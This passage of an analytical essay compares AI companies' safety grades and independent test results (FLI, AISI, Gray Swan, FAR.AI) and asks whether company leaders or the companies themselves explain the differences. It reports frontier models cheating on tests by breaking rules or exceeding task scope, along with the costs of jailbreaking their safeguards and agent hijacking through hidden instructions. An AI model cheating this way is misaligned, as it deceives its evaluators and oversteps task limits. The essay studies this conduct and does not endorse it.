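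xAI could have afforded more safety staff, so its late start and smaller resources are not a convincing defence. SpaceX admits in its filing that some AI competitors have more resources and that its own AI products have fewer customers. But thirty more safety staff at $1 million each would have cost $30 million a year, and xAI was worth $250 billion when SpaceX bought it. By August 2026 SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable losses in lawsuits of all kinds, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026), which was enough to pay those thirty people for almost twelve years. xAI also blocked the worst edits on X about two weeks after the flood of images began, so it could probably have done so before the launch.

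The argument is better when applied to users, which latecomers lack. Competition can push companies into niches, and the leading companies had left this one empty. Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps into the top ten, and its average daily downloads were 72% higher in most of January than in the same part of December. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who worked on responsible AI, told the Post that other companies were also loosening guardrails as they tried to show growth. But competition does not explain why xAI chose this niche, since Cohere also trailed the leaders and pursued business customers instead.

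The last reply is that what leaders say is a poor measure of what they value, so Chin and colleagues used CEOs' donations instead of their speeches. By that standard Musk's worry about AI looks sincere, since he paid for safety research long before he had an AI company to promote. In 2024 he also backed a California safety bill that would have applied to xAI. But the bill would have bound his rivals as well, so his support doesn't show that he was willing to adopt such rules before they did.

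Musk's record as a manager was a better guide to xAI's conduct than his words or his donations. After he bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, he cut its staff drastically, including content moderators, and restored many banned accounts. A prediction based on those months would have been much more accurate than one based on the pause letter. It could have been made in advance, because the Twitter record was public before xAI released anything, but upper echelons theory has no rule for choosing that record over the letter.

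Musk also runs SpaceX's rocket business, so comparing it with xAI keeps the leader the same while changing the field. NASA's engineers had to certify SpaceX's spacecraft before astronauts could fly in them. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and the company loses its own property when a rocket explodes. Grok's image editor did not have to be certified, and most of the people it harmed were not its customers.

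## Safety grades and test results across AI companies

xAI is only one company, and its record can't show how much AI companies differ in general. Since July 2026, outsiders have published one set of grades and three sets of test results that each cover several companies. In principle, researchers could divide up the variation in these figures as they did with profits and social responsibility. The arithmetic is easy, but there are so few companies and models that it settles very little.

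### Nine companies' grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used the American university scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the domains. The existential safety domain covers a company's strategy, research and monitoring for keeping very advanced AI under control.

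| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

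Companies' grades vary widely on information sharing (average 1.6, standard deviation 0.95) and less widely on existential safety (average 0.4, standard deviation 0.57). The existential safety grades vary less partly because six companies got an F, the lowest possible grade.

The uniformly bad grades have simpler explanations than institutional isomorphism, though they look like the similarity it predicts. Nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so no company could have earned an A by copying another. Competition may also matter. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, neither committed to moving first. Its evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the pauses that each company later made on its own.

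In a variance decomposition of all 54 domain grades, converted to numbers, differences between companies account for 74% of the variation and differences between domains for 14%. The remaining 12% comes from companies that did unusually well or badly in a particular domain. The company share expected by chance is 15%. By comparison, differences between companies accounted for between 32% and 48% of the variation in American profits.

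But these grades are the judgments of seven reviewers, who read the evidence on each company and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A halo effect like the one in ratings of social responsibility would raise the company share even if the companies' conduct varied a lot between domains.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If their scores for a company were typically half a point from the average, the average of seven reviewers' scores would be uncertain by about 0.2 points (0.5 divided by the square root of 7). That is far more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but far less than the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

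Companies also get credit on some indicators for being open with the institute. The five companies that answered its survey are the top five in the table. Answering was one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers gave reviewers more evidence. But a company that takes safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it, so the overlap doesn't show that answering the survey caused the high rankings.

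Overall scores differ by home country as well as by company. Grouping the nine companies by country, with Google DeepMind counted as American because of its owner, accounts for 53% of the variation, against a baseline of 25%. National regulation seems a poor explanation for this, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, yet Mistral, which is French and signed the EU's code of practice, came last. Coercive pressure is clearest at Z.ai, whose rating the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

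### Five models in the British tests

Test results depend less on reviewers' impressions than safety grades do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often AI models cheated in its tests of hacking ability by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested cheated some of the time.

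The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports each model's cheating rate over 475 runs. Among the three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Of the two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

The five rates average 11.0%, and their squared distances from that average add up to 26.2. OpenAI's three models average 12.7%, which is 1.7 points above the overall average, and Anthropic's two average 8.45%, which is 2.55 points below it. The difference between the companies accounts for 3 × 1.7² + 2 × 2.55² = 21.7, or 83% of the total.

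The 83% share is well above the 25% expected by chance (one added dummy variable divided by four), but it could still be luck. There are ten ways to pick which two of the five models belong to the second company, and the real grouping gives the highest share of the ten. A random grouping would therefore do as well one time in ten. Researchers usually want a chance of one in 20 or less before they rule out luck, and no result from five models and two companies could reach that standard, however wide the gap. If AISI had tested two more Anthropic models and both had cheated less than every OpenAI model, there would have been 35 possible groupings and the chance would have been one in 35.

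A different calculation seems to give a much stronger answer. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports the number of runs in which each OpenAI model cheated: 67, 54 and 60, or 181 out of 1,425. The rates for the Anthropic models imply about 80 out of 950. If all five models had the same underlying tendency to cheat, a gap this large would turn up only about once in a thousand repetitions. (The true odds are less extreme if several runs used the same task, because those runs are not fully independent.)

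Both calculations are right. The second shows that these particular OpenAI models probably do cheat more in these tests than these Anthropic models. The first concerns whether OpenAI's models in general cheat more than Anthropic's, and for that the sample is five models, not 2,375 runs. More runs would make the five rates more precise but would not increase the sample size.

Even five may be too high a count. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closely related, because a company usually carries over much of its training data and methods from one version to the next. A trait that arose by accident in one version could persist in the next two. This inflates the company share, as lasting luck does with profits.

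AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that how developers train their models matters a great deal. Since each company chooses its training methods, this would produce a company effect, but the effect would not show who at the company made the choice.

### Nine of Gray Swan's twenty models

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. News coverage concentrated on the best and worst models. The reported rates included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

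These rates average 25.3%, and their squared distances from that average add up to 3,411. Only Google has more than one model here. Its two rates each lie 27.4 points from their own average of 35.4%, so 2 × 27.4², or 1,502, of the total is variation within Google. The remaining 1,909, or 56%, is variation between companies. That is less than random numbers would produce on average, which is 75% for five models from four companies (three dummy variables divided by four degrees of freedom).

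*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Gray Swan and Faisal, 2026) gives exact rates for four more models from the same companies.

| Company | Cheating rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% | 7.4% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | 29.8% |
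| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | 50.9% |

With nine models, the company share is 58% and the baseline falls to 38%, so the company share is now higher than chance alone would predict. The difference still isn't convincing, because if the nine rates were assigned at random to four companies with the same numbers of models, the company share would be at least as high about one time in five.

The result also depends heavily on individual models. Removing Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the company share from 58% to 94%, and removing Grok 4.7 as well lowers it to 55%. The nine models are also not a fair sample of the 20, since they include both ends of the ranking but none of the four models with freely downloadable weights, which cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the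 makers of such models.

The rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, so its gap with the OpenAI models could be much smaller or larger. A margin of that size could not explain the gap of almost 55 points between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both come from a laboratory that Demis Hassabis runs. That gap is larger than the difference between any two companies' averages in the table.

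The ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic also reversed between the two sets of tests. The OpenAI models cheated about one and a half times as often as the Anthropic ones in AISI's tests, but in Gray Swan's, the Anthropic models in the table cheated almost eight times as often as the OpenAI ones. Altman and Amodei were in charge throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal. The tasks were different, the OpenAI models were newer, and OpenAI had a strong reason to train its models not to cheat after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes another test, of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in which a Claude model had the lowest rate, at 0%.

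Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. There is no sign that Kolter's position affected the ranking. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that companies can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the results harder for others to check.

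The ranking changes again with the type of test. Gray Swan also measures how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, and Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant. A company effect on one kind of safety is therefore weak evidence about the same company's record on another.

### A hundredfold gap in safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found the widest gap when it tested one model from each of four companies in July 2026. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives estimates of $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than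 $14,000, at least 240 times the estimate for Grok 4.5.

Variance decomposition cannot help explain this gap because there is only one model per company. The company accounts for 100% of the variation, but so would the model's name, and the share expected by chance is also 100% (three divided by three).

According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known type that already had a defence, and other developers were already using those defences. The companies with weak safeguards could therefore have had better ones without inventing anything. FAR.AI also says that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, which a company can't make up in the month before a release. Its description of security as "a choice, not a limit of technology" is therefore a little too simple.

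The four companies' safety frameworks are much more alike than their safeguards, which differ more than a hundredfold in the protection they provide. This is the pattern one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. It doesn't prove decoupling, however, because a framework usually requires strong safeguards only once a model passes some threshold, and a company might say that its model had not reached it.

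The tests also give some independent support to the institute's grades. The institute graded Anthropic and OpenAI highest of these four companies, Google DeepMind third and xAI last. FAR.AI's results, published later, have the same two companies ahead, then Google DeepMind, then xAI. A random ranking would match the grades this closely one time in 12. The averages of Gray Swan's nine rates also follow this pattern, although the Google average depends on one model with very bad results. This agreement makes it more likely that the companies really do differ in how much care they take. xAI's results also fit what is known of its small safety team and late framework.

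### Company or leader

Even if the company effect is real, these tests can't be used to determine whether leaders cause it. Each company had one leader while it built the tested models, so replacing "OpenAI" with "Altman" and "Anthropic" with "Amodei" in the British data gives the same 83%. Using the names of the people who ran training, or of whoever wrote the software that scored the models' answers, also gives 83%. The same problem arises with American companies that had only one CEO, and testing more models from the same companies under the same leaders would not solve it.

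We should expect a company effect even if the leader hardly matters, because models from one company share data, code, computers and staff. The people who decide how to reward a model in training probably influence its cheating rate far more than the chief executive, who may never see the reward settings. A leader can still matter indirectly, by deciding how many people work on reducing cheating and whether a bad test result delays a release.

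Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from a D to an F and Meta rose from a D to a D+, with Musk and Zuckerberg in charge the whole time. Knowing who runs a company therefore isn't enough to predict its grade six months later. The changes don't disprove leaders' influence, though, because leaders can change their priorities and reviewers can change a grade after looking at new evidence.

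The most useful data would come from companies that change leaders. An old model doesn't change, so if a company keeps it available, testers can give models from before and after the succession the same test on the same day, an advantage that researchers who study profits don't have. If they tested three models from each period, each later model might cheat less than every earlier one. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. But models may be improving everywhere, so the testers would also need to compare the change with any change over the same years at companies that kept their leaders.

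Leadership changes will accumulate slowly. If the five founder-led companies changed leaders about as often as the American companies in Quigley and Hambrick's data, there would be about nine changes in ten years. Berry and Fowler could not reliably detect small effects even with hundreds of companies.

Cases where a leader changed companies without their staff would also help isolate the leader's influence. But most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft with Mustafa Suleyman, so any resemblance between the two companies' models could come from the staff.

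There have been many more leadership changes below the chief executive. OpenAI and xAI have both lost many heads of research and safety since 2023. A record of who led each model's training and safety testing, matched with results from a common test, would give researchers dozens of changes to study instead of a handful. It would also fit Hambrick and Mason's focus on the whole top team.

Upper echelons theory also needs evidence that the differences between companies match their leaders' values or experience, and with so few leaders it is easy to find a match by accident. If exactly two of the five leaders of the main American companies share a trait, such as a scientific doctorate or a previous career in investment, there is a one in ten chance that those two happen to run the two best-graded companies. A researcher who tried ten unrelated traits like this would have about a 65% chance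 of finding at least one that fitted perfectly. The researcher would have to choose the trait before seeing the grades and base that choice on something other than speeches. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to what the companies did.

Internal records could help identify the cause better than any of these comparisons. For each model, they would show how much computing power and staff time went to safety, which test results reached the chief executive before release, and what he decided. If two chief executives received similar warnings about similar models and only one delayed release, that would be evidence about the leaders even if neither company had changed its chief executive. Lawsuits have already revealed some internal material about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it mostly concerns contracts,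 boards and scandals rather than the training choices that determine how often a model cheats.
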